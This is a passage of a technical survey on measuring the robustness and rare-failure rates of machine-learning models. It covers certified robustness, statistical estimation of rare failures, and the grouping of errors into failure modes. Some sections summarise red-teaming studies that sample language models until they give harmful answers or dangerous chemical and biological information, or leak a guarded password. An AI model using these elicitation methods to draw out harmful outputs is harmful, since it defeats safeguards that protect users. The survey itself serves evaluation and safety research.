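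Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". When a network masks its gradients, for example by rounding its inputs, CLEVER measures zero slope and gives a fragile network a high robustness score. CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp satisfies the theory and has almost the same effect. If the ramps take up one ten-millionth of the range of a single input, there is about a 95% chance that none of the 512,000 samples lands on one. Goodfellow added that the user gets no warning when this happens.

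*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), by the score's designers, Weng, Zhang and colleagues, replies that the score is for people with full access to the network, who can get around masked gradients in the same ways as an attacker. To test this, they added two gradient-masking steps to an ImageNet network and ignored them when computing the gradient. For random wrong labels, the average score fell from 0.356 to 0.262 with coarser colours and to 0.278 with JPEG compression, so neither step inflated it.

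The reply deals with masking that the tester knows about, a case where Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might work. The objection about unnoticed masking still stands. CLEVER is therefore best used to compare networks or to spot weak attacks. If an attack needs changes much larger than the score, a better attack may exist.

When a tester can't compute gradients, *Scoring Black-Box Models for Adversarial Robustness* (Vora and Samala, 2022) suggests fitting a linear model to the network's outputs near each input and averaging the absolute values of its weights. On CIFAR-10, this "brittle-score" ranked six networks almost in order of their accuracy under attack, with one tie. But the score fell only from 0.6028 to 0.5956 while that accuracy rose from 0% to 66.56%. An assessor would have to repeat the sampling to check whether such small differences are reliable. An average slope can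 also miss a steep slope in one direction.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier whose slope they can limit, so they don't have to measure the original network's slope. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the original network (the base classifier) on each, and returns the most common answer. The noise has the same standard deviation, σ, for every input value.

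Suppose the base classifier gives the correct label on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. The smoothed classifier then keeps that label under every change with an L2 norm below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, a share of 0.99 gives 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16, and a share of 0.80 gives 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42.

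The formula follows from treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image. An attacker who shifts the image by a distance r shifts the whole cloud by r. The guarantee has to hold for the worst base classifier that is correct on a share p of the original cloud. That classifier is correct only on the side facing away from the shift, since those points lose the most probability when the cloud moves. Its boundary is flat, at right angles to the shift, and σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. The shift moves the centre r closer to the boundary, so the correct share becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

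Later work showed that Φ⁻¹ of the share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so smoothing also limits slope. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives the same radius.

With σ = 0.5, the example network classifies about 84% of noisy copies of (1, 0.5) correctly, so the radius is 0.49. This is close to the original network's true L2 limit of 0.5 because the nearby boundary is straight. For a linear classifier, the radius equals the true limit.

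Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Train the base classifier on images with the same level of noise, because an ordinary network may not recognise such noisy images.
2. Run it on 100 noisy copies of the test image and note the most common label.
3. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that label appears. Reusing the first 100 would bias the count upwards.
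4. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the label's share, for example at 99.9% confidence.
5. If the bound is above one half, use it as p and report the label and radius. Otherwise, abstain.

At 99.9% confidence, the resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of giving any particular image a radius that is too large.

### Accuracy and cost of smoothing

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images. An image counts toward certified accuracy only if its certified radius is at least the value in the first column.

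| L2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean images correctly, so even the lowest noise level reduces accuracy by about nine points. These figures date from 2019. Smoothing can now do better because later methods use a second model to remove the noise before classifying the image.

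The number of noisy copies sampled also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the 99.9% confidence bound on p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. A million copies would raise it only to 4.35σ. The paper lists a certified accuracy of 19% at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.5, but 100,000 copies at that noise level can't certify a radius above 1.91, so the listed noise level is probably a mistake.

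Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can make the classifier abstain more often, even within the certified radius, by moving an image to where the vote is nearly tied.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. If p is 0.99, the base classifier may still be wrong on 1% of the noisy copies and on an image very close to the original. The smoothed classifier tolerates such errors because it returns the most common answer across the noisy copies. A company that certifies the smoothed classifier but runs the base classifier once per image to save time has no guarantee for the system it uses.

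An L2 radius also guarantees little about L-infinity changes, which can alter every pixel. On an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, changing each value by ε gives an L2 norm of 388ε. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers an ε of only 0.76/255, less than one brightness level. The same problem affects networks with built-in L2 limits. On CIFAR-10, BRONet-L has a certified accuracy of 42.5% at an L2 radius of 108/255, which covers an ε of about 1.9/255. SABR, a training method aimed at L-infinity changes, reached 62.6% at an ε of 2/255.

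*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how smoothing with other kinds of noise can give guarantees for perturbation sets of other shapes. Wong and Kolter combined smoothing with their learned perturbation sets and certified image-segmentation networks against changes in lighting.

### Can robustness be only 1/√d of the best possible?

A certified radius does not show how much more robust another classifier could be on the same task. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, prove that the smallest harmful change for a network can be as little as about 1/√d the size of the smallest harmful change for the best possible classifier, where d is the number of input values. This result compares two classifiers, while the earlier comparison between chosen and random changes concerned a single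 model.

In their simplest case, d random points in d dimensions each have their own label, and every coordinate comes from a standard normal distribution. The points are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the label of the nearest point can withstand any change smaller than about half that distance, or 71 when d = 10,000. The network in the theorem must give a score of exactly 1 for each point's own label and 0 for every other label. The proof treats it as linear, so the score for one label cannot depend on any direction spanned by the other d − 1 points, which leaves only one direction. A typical point has length √d, but its component in that direction is only about 1, so a change of roughly constant size alters the answer however large d is. Gao and colleagues call this loss of information "feature compression".

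This network is fragile because it must produce exact scores, whereas a classifier only needs the correct score to be the highest. Picking the nearest point xj is the same as picking the highest value of xj·x − ‖xj‖²/2, and a one-layer linear network can compute those values. A network can therefore be as robust as the best classifier on this task. The theorem describes one solution, which training might or might not find.

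Another theorem covers 2^d points with two labels, again for linear networks with exact outputs. The extension to nonlinear networks covers only very small changes around a point. It derives the 1/√d ratio by assuming that the network's gradients point in random directions, unrelated to the direction between the classes. The ratio follows largely from this assumption, because random directions in d dimensions are nearly at right angles when d is large. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces such gradients.

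The experiments support the theory for small artificial problems, with d no higher than 17. In nine of ten linear networks with d = 12, the measured ratio was close to the prediction (for example, 0.166 against a predicted 0.148). The tenth also classified every training point correctly, but its ratio was 0.78 instead of the predicted 0.07, so accurate training does not always lead to the fragile solution. A larger batch had an average ratio of 0.36 against a predicted 0.33, but that average excluded 2 of the 20 accurate networks because their weights did not closely match the theory.

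The results on real images don't follow 1/√d. On five handwritten 7s, the smallest harmful change the attack found was 25% to 82% of the estimated best possible value, whereas 1/√d is 3.6% for these 784-pixel images. On four ImageNet photographs of dogs, it was 6% to 8%, whereas 1/√d is below 0.3%. The best possible value is uncertain for photographs, because Gao and colleagues used half the distance to the closest picture of another breed, and nobody knows whether any classifier could stay correct that far from the original. The photograph results suggest that networks are much less robust than they could be, but they do not establish how the gap grows with the number of pixels.

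## Estimating how often rare failures occur

The certified networks described so far still get many inputs wrong or leave them without a guarantee, so anyone deciding whether to use one needs to know how often it will fail. The strictest limits that safety engineers set on failure rates are far lower than ordinary testing can measure.

### Safety integrity levels

Many industries sort their systems into safety integrity levels, each with a tolerable failure rate. Lohn lists the approximate rates.

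| Standard | Least demanding level | Most demanding level |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software (DO-178C) | One failure in 1,000 hours | One in a billion hours |
| Cars (ISO 26262) | One in a million hours | One in 100 million hours |
| Any industry, for systems in occasional use (IEC 61508) | One in 10 uses | One in 10,000 uses |

For cars, the level depends on how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver can regain control. An airbag that inflates without cause falls under the strictest level, and the loss of both rear lights falls under the mildest.

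To meet the mildest aviation level, Lohn's classifier, which processes ten images per second, must misread no more than one image in 36 million. The mildest level for cars is a thousand times stricter. This calculation counts every misread image as a failure, but the levels apply to whole functions, and engineers can build a reliable function from less reliable parts. Combining two parts helps only if they fail independently, though, and networks trained on different images can still misread the same adversarial examples.

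Some standards reject such figures for software. DO-178C states that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error the way they can for random hardware faults. Lohn therefore treats the rates only as a rough guide.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a model makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, and showing that a rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without an error. Lohn's classifier would need 108 million images, or 3,000 hours of operation. Showing that a model meets the strictest aviation level would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

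A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n. A developer who then fixes the fault needs new trials to claim 3/n, because the fix adapted the model to the old ones.

Measuring a rate takes even more trials than bounding it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a failure rate of one in 100,000. Estimating it with a standard error of one in a million, or 10% of its value, takes about ten million trials.

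### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common during the test and then corrects for this. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q that favours failures, instead of the real distribution p. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · sum over the n trials of [ p(x)/q(x) if the model fails on x, and 0 otherwise ].

In the example network, suppose x1 stays at 1 and sensor noise gives x2 a normal distribution around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.105. The network fails when x2 is negative, which happens about once in a million readings. If the tester draws x2 around 0 instead, with the same spread, half of the trials fail. To correct for this, the tester counts a failure near x2 = 0 as 0.000012 of a failure, and one at −0.1 as 0.00000013. With 1,000 trials, the estimate has a standard error of about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 190 million trials for the same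 precision.

### Multilevel splitting

Choosing q was easy because the failures of the example network are easy to locate. Multilevel splitting does not require the tester to know where they are. It needs only a score that shows how close the model is to failing, such as the margin. The steps are:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the real distribution and compute their margins.
2. Keep the 100 inputs with the lowest margins, and use the highest margin among them as a threshold.
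3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy in many small random steps. Reject any step that takes the margin back above the threshold, and accept the others with probabilities that keep the inputs distributed as they would be in reality below that threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches 0, then multiply together the shares of inputs that passed each stage.

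For the sensor noise above, the thresholds are about 0.73, 0.51, 0.35, 0.22, 0.10 and 0. At each of the six stages, one input in ten passes, so the estimated failure rate is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

The six sets contain 6,000 inputs, but every small step requires a run of the network, so taking ten steps per copy brings the total to 51,000 runs. If the copies were fully independent, the standard error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need about 19 million runs to match it. Splitting's advantage grows as failures become rarer, because a rate ten times lower adds only one stage to splitting but requires ten times as many runs of plain sampling.

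*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied splitting to a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verifiers had already determined which of the network's 500 specifications had counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172 that had one, while ten billion plain samples missed eight. A typical run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

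Webb and colleagues used 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per copy, so each round of moves took ten million runs. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with these settings would take about 50 million runs, a modest saving over plain sampling.

If no counterexample exists, the threshold never reaches 0. Webb and colleagues therefore stopped once the estimate fell below a chosen minimum and reported it as zero. Because this zero is a statistical result, it does not prove that no counterexample exists.

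### Dependent samples and missed regions

The copies in splitting are not fully independent. After several stages, all 1,000 inputs may descend from a few of the original ones, and if they have moved too little, they are nearly duplicates. In Webb and colleagues' tests, keeping up to half of the inputs at each stage instead of a tenth biased the estimates and made the number of steps each copy takes matter more, although in theory keeping a larger share makes the estimate less variable. Colour images also needed more steps than handwritten digits. A tester can double the number of steps and check whether the estimate changes.

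Missed failure regions are harder to detect. Suppose a fault makes the example network also fail whenever x2 exceeds 1, even though the margin stays high just below that value. Such readings also occur about once in a million, so the true failure rate is now two in a million. Importance sampling around x2 = 0 almost never reaches the new region, and splitting discards the inputs near it because their margins are high. Both methods would still give an estimate of one in a million. Repeated runs would produce similar estimates, so close agreement between them is no evidence that the tester has found every kind of failure.

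### Learning from weaker versions

Some failures can't be scored by degree. A robot, for example, either falls or stays up. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would have to run more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the humanoid was trained on.

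Earlier versions of the humanoid had fallen much more often. The researchers used the records from its training to teach a second network to predict, from the starting position, how likely the humanoid was to fall. They used this predictor in two ways.

To find failures, they drew many starting positions and ran the one with the highest predicted risk. This reduced the median number of episodes needed to find a fall on the humanoid from 110,000 to 33, and the number needed to find a crash in a driving simulator from 1,000 to 5. Replaying the starting positions that had caused falls in training was simpler, but it took a median of about 10,000 episodes on the humanoid and in one case found nothing.

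To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling and chose each position in proportion to the square root of its predicted risk. Relative to its natural frequency, a position with a predicted risk of 4% was therefore twice as likely to be tested as one with a risk of 1%. When chance also affects the outcome, this rule gives the least variable estimate if the predictions are right. The table shows how many episodes each method needed to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

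| Task | Plain sampling | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The savings are smaller than in the search for a single failure because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

The predictor doesn't have to get the overall level of risk right, since halving every prediction leaves the choice of test cases unchanged. But the weaker versions must fail in ways related to how the final version fails. If the final version has an entirely new weakness, the predictor may direct tests away from it. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside, so that the two together need at most twice as much testing as plain sampling alone.

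### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular token next. They used three small transformers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. They established the true rates, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, with 4.3 billion runs per case. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

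Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token and then apply importance sampling. ITGIS uses gradients to find which tokens help at each position, treating each position separately. MHIS changes one token at a time and keeps track of the whole input, so it can find tokens that help only in combination.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal numbers, or activations, without needing an input that produces the token. GLD fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score. QLD splits the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. Suppose the model outputs the token only when each part takes a value that occurs once in 10,000 runs. If the parts are independent, both values occur together once in 100 million runs. A sample of 65,536 runs would contain about 6.5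 examples of each value but almost certainly no run with both. Recombining the parts would produce about 43 artificial examples with both values.

Both search methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did better than QLD, and GLD was barely better than always guessing the same number. ITGIS did best on smaller models and MHIS on larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

Wu and Hilton still favour more work on extrapolation, because a search can be hopeless even when the rate is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives the right rate for that output. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) takes extrapolation further by estimating a network's average output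 without running the network on any samples. The method works on wide networks with random weights, so its value for trained models is still unknown.

The ranking of the methods depends on how the errors are scored. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the same models and texts and found that the search methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but usually overestimated the rates. Wu and Hilton had corrected each method's estimates using the true rates, which nobody would have in practice.

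Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the activations, was generally more accurate than QLD when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, although the two methods nearly tied on one measure for the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates counted much more heavily. Someone deciding whether a potentially dangerous model is safe to release may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

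### From single tokens to whole responses

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model. The model gave harmful responses to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

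One study estimated the rates of rare harmful responses with fewer samples by altering the model's activations to make those responses more likely, sampling from the altered model, and weighting each response by its probability under the original model relative to the altered one. This required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and rates of about one in 10,000 could be estimated from 500 responses. Harmless-looking rewordings of a request changed the rate of harmful responses by several orders of magnitude, so the rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

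Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do not use the altered model. They apply a form of splitting to unfinished responses and move more of the sampling to those that seem likely to end badly. Judging the unfinished responses is the difficult part. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a perfect score before the first token would already equal the probability that the tester wants to estimate.

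### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A company may test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest query in a large deployment will be. They measure each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to the score −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, which CLEVER also uses, suggests that the highest scores often rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers therefore fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

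Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has halved, and a straight-line extrapolation halves it again with each further factor of ten. The forecast is therefore 10^−2 for one query in 10,000 and 10^−1 for one in 100,000. Under this forecast, some queries in deployment will produce the behaviour one time in ten, even though no test query came close to producing it reliably.

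Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests to Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts for the riskiest query came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 are for the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

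Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts can fail badly if the test lacks a rare kind of query that appears in deployment. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

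No forecasting method can learn about a kind of query absent from its data, so Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained each model to make its own worst failures easier to forecast. The squared error of the forecasts on new tasks fell by a factor of about 60 for a language model guarding a password, and by a factor of 14 for a program finding its way through a grid with traps.

Such training can improve the forecast by making the model more likely to fail. In one run without safeguards, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The researchers prevented this by ignoring any training signal that would raise a risk score. They also checked for leaks later in the response, which the score did not cover, and found none in the trained model.

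### Every estimate assumes an input distribution

A model's failure rate depends on the distribution of its inputs, so it can change when the mix of inputs changes, as the speech recogniser's error rate did when more of the speakers were men. For rare failures the change can be very large. If a model fails on only one kind of input and that kind becomes a hundred times more common, its failure rate rises a hundredfold. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ enormously in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. An attacker who finds one failing input can send it every time, so a low failure rate offers little protection against attack, and a worst-case proof is needed instead.

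Some researchers choose an artificial distribution to compare models on equal terms. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into strings of tokens and use splitting to find prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive responses. They need only the model's responses, so they could test closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the estimated rates varied substantially with the method of generating prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

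A developer with access to real conversations can make better estimates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next response. OpenAI counts the bad responses to forecast how often they will occur, and can check the forecast after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tested this method on four models with about 1.3 million conversations, and finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at real usage.

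The news site AlgeriaTech reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and occasionally by a factor of about 10. Outside assessors rarely have such data, but they can use public conversations. OpenAI also tried this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. By the 3/n rule, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of responses.

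Old conversations can't include uses that people will invent only after the new model is available. AlgeriaTech also reports that OpenAI's method can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that answers a billion messages a day, behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day.

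## Grouping failures to find their causes

A failure rate shows how often a model fails, but not on which inputs or why. A classifier that gets 2% of its inputs wrong may make scattered mistakes, or it may misread every photograph taken at night. *ProbeLLM* (2026) calls a single wrong output a failure case, and a recurring pattern of errors across related inputs a failure mode. Developers can act on a failure mode, for example by collecting more night photographs.

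The usual way to get from a list of errors to a failure mode is as follows:

1. Represent each input by features, which are numbers that describe what it contains.
2. Find regions of the feature space where errors concentrate.
3. Describe each region in words.
4. Check on new data that the description predicts errors.

### Decision trees and failure directions

Single pixels make poor features because they don't correspond to anything a person would recognise. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) instead uses features from the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network, which are easier for people to interpret. This network doesn't have to be the one being tested.

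The tool Barlow works on one class at a time. It selects the 20 features most informative about whether the tested network errs, then fits a decision tree, at most three questions deep, to predict the errors. Each end point of the tree is a group of images, such as purses with a low value of feature 1456. A person works out what a feature represents by looking at the images where its value is highest, heatmaps of where it responds in them, and copies altered to increase its value.

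Feature 1456 responded to buckles. An ordinary ImageNet network misclassified 30.9% of purse images overall, but 41.8% of those with little sign of a buckle, and this group contained 64% of the errors. It follows that the group made up 47% of the purse images and that the error rate on the rest was 21%.

Singla and colleagues ran this analysis on the training set, which has about 1,300 images per class. With that many images, the gap of 21 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance can't explain it. With the 50 images per class in the validation set, the standard error would be about 13 points. But the network's error rate on training images may differ from its error rate on new ones.

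Barlow also found that when the network answered "Rhodesian Ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong 20.9% of the time, but 31.8% of the time if the image showed no collar. Collars don't indicate breed, so training on more photographs of dogs without collars should help. The network also relied too much on buckles to recognize purses. Buckles are a real part of many purses, and Singla and colleagues suggest masking them during training. Some features are harder to interpret. Four of the 14 machine-learning practitioners who tried Barlow could not describe the features in one of their two examples, in some cases because a feature mixed concepts such as sky and wires.

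A tree would have to be very deep to capture a pattern spread thinly over many features. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) uses a linear classifier instead. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues represent held-out images with CLIP, a network that turns images and captions into vectors in the same space. For each class, they find the flat boundary that best separates the model's errors from its successes, and treat the direction perpendicular to it as the failure mode. In the example network, points near (1, 0.5) become errors exactly when x2 is negative, so the failure direction is (0, −1).

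Captions are embedded in the same space as images, so they can describe the failure direction. Jain and colleagues subtract the vector for "a photo of a cat" from the vector for a more detailed caption, then measure how closely the difference aligns with that direction. For one CIFAR-10 network, the caption for the hardest cat images described a white cat on grass.

They tested the method on failures they had deliberately caused. In one test, they trained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using data in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images the method flagged as likely errors. In another test, they removed most examples of one subclass from each of 20 categories, such as beavers from aquatic mammals. The top caption named that subclass in 80% of the categories.

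The method also found a failure nobody had planted. Among chest X-rays of patients without fluid around the lungs, 38% were taken from front to back, but these made up 60% of the flagged images. The published figures imply an error rate of about 18% on front-to-back images and 9% on the others. Hospitals often take front-to-back X-rays when a patient is too ill to stand, and the images are usually less clear. The network may have used the position as a sign of illness, or the blur may have caused the errors. Grouping the errors can't distinguish these explanations. The method finds only one direction per class, so it can miss a second failure mode in the same class.

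### Unlikely features and controllable attributes

Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, look for inputs that are unusual from the network's point of view. They model the probability density of the features F that a classifier extracts from its training images as a mixture of K bell-shaped clusters:

p(F) = sum over k of πₖ · N(F; μₖ, Σₖ).

Here πₖ is the weight of cluster k, μₖ its centre and Σₖ its spread. An input counts as a likely error if its density is below a threshold chosen on validation data. With a single cluster in one dimension, a feature value four standard deviations from the centre has about 1/3,000 (e^(−8)) of the density at the centre.

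On CIFAR-100, misclassified test images tended to have lower densities, but density predicted these errors only about as well as calibrated confidence on one network and less well on another. Density was more useful for detecting adversarial examples, where its AUROC was between 0.76 and 1.00 and confidence was unreliable. The attacks were FGSM and a repeated version of it, neither of which is designed to keep the density high. An attacker who knows about the detector could add that goal. The method also doesn't identify what the suspicious inputs it returns have in common, so someone still has to group them.

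A generator with controllable attributes can produce images of conditions that the test set lacks. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, used StyleGAN2, whose internal settings each tend to control one visual attribute. They ranked the settings by how fast the classifier's probability for the correct digit changed with each one, averaged over many generated images. They then moved one influential setting at a time until the probability for the correct digit fell to 0.5.

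The training images included blurred and noisy digits. Of the ten most influential settings, three added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid part of it and one made it fainter. Standard lists of image corruptions don't include such changes of shape. The classifier recognised 3s and 9s less reliably than 0s and 7s under these changes.

Averaging can hide a failure condition. If raising a setting harms half the images and helps the other half, its average effect is close to zero. Le Coz and colleagues demonstrated the method only on handwritten digits, which are much easier to generate than street scenes.

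### Ten false alarms among 200 groups

Searching many groups produces apparent patterns by chance. Suppose an assessor compares the error rate in each of 200 groups with the rate elsewhere, and none of the groups has a real defect. Testing each group at the 5% level will still flag about 200 × 0.05 = 10 of them. If the tests are independent, the chance of flagging none is about one in 30,000.

The strictest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With a level of 0.05 and 200 groups, a group's p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the group has no defect) must be at most 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank r at which the p-value is at most q · r/200, and reports the first r groups. With q = 10%, the first four limits are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015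 and 0.0020. If the smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012 and 0.0040, and all later ones exceed their limits, the assessor reports three groups. Under suitable conditions, at most 10% of the reported groups are false positives on average.

Retesting the groups on new data is a further safeguard. If the assessor retests the ten false groups at the 5% level, only 0.5 will pass on average. There is still a 40% chance that at least one passes, so the second test also needs a correction, but only for ten groups.

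New data also correct the estimate of how often the model fails on a group of images. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that correctly classifies 90% of images of zebras with people. If a search returns only the misclassified 10%, the network's accuracy on such images appears to be zero. The assessor should therefore describe the group first, then collect new images that fit the description, whether or not the model classifies them correctly.

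Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured how well such safeguards work. Their procedure, JANUS, takes a list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions and creates decoys by shuffling the yes-or-no answers among the questions. If five of 1,000 decoys show an error difference above some threshold, about one of 200 real properties would be expected to exceed it by chance. If ten do, an estimated 10% of those findings are false. Properties that pass must also show a difference of at least ten points, in the same direction, on held-out questions.

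Researchers measured false reports from JANUS by shuffling the errors so that no real pattern remained. They also simulated data with one real pattern to see how often JANUS would find it.

| Set-up | At least one false report, JANUS | At least one false report, Benjamini–Hochberg | JANUS finds a real 15-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 questions, 10 properties | 3.3% | 1.4% | 8.7% |
| 150 questions, 7 properties | 2.6% | 1.6% | 9.7% |
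| 115 questions, 41 properties | 8.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% |

With the same held-out check, Benjamini–Hochberg gave fewer false reports than decoys, so there is little reason to prefer decoys when p-values are available. The true difference had to be 36 to 47 points, depending on the set-up, for JANUS to detect it about 80% of the time.

JANUS confirmed six patterns in the real errors of Claude Haiku 4.5 in the first set-up. Five were versions of one problem with questions that required several table lookups. The error rate on these questions was 65%, compared with 7.5% on the others. JANUS confirmed no patterns in the other two set-ups, which are public benchmarks, but with so few questions, this is weak evidence that no pattern exists. In a separate analysis of the third set-up, one property had a difference of 36 points in the first half of the data and only 5 in the second.

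### Failure descriptions from language models

Language models can now propose the descriptions. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to list conditions that might confuse an object detector, such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck". A second model, which handles images and text, scores how well each object fits each description. The method keeps a description if errors become more common as the fit improves.

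They tested this on photographs for which experts had defined 21 failure modes, after replacing all other errors with correct answers. The method produced 102 descriptions. Of these, 74% matched a real failure mode, and together they covered 90% of the real ones. An earlier method that combines tags, such as "bicycle" and "occluded", produced 3,666 groups, of which 36% matched a real failure mode, and together they covered 71% of the real ones. A language model judged the matches, so the percentages are approximate. About a quarter of the new method's descriptions were false even though the data had no unrelated errors, and ordinary data would probably produce more.

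Such figures require a full list of the model's failure modes, which nobody has for an ordinary model. Plumb and colleagues therefore planted failures by mislabelling chosen kinds of training image. They define the discovery rate as the share of planted failure modes that a method finds, and the false discovery rate as the share of reported groups that match no planted failure mode. Suppose a model has three planted failures and a method reports five groups. If two of those groups each match a different failure and the rest match none, the discovery rate is 67% and the false discovery rate is 60%. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) reports that these tests showed existing methods struggle when a model has several failure modes at once.

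*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations for why AI agents fail. These agents are language models that use tools to complete multi-step tasks. Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet but never saves the report. A language model proposes a cause, then builds new tasks that share the suspected trigger but change the subject or the file format. The error counts as a habit of the agent if at least three new tasks are run and it recurs in at least two thirds of them.

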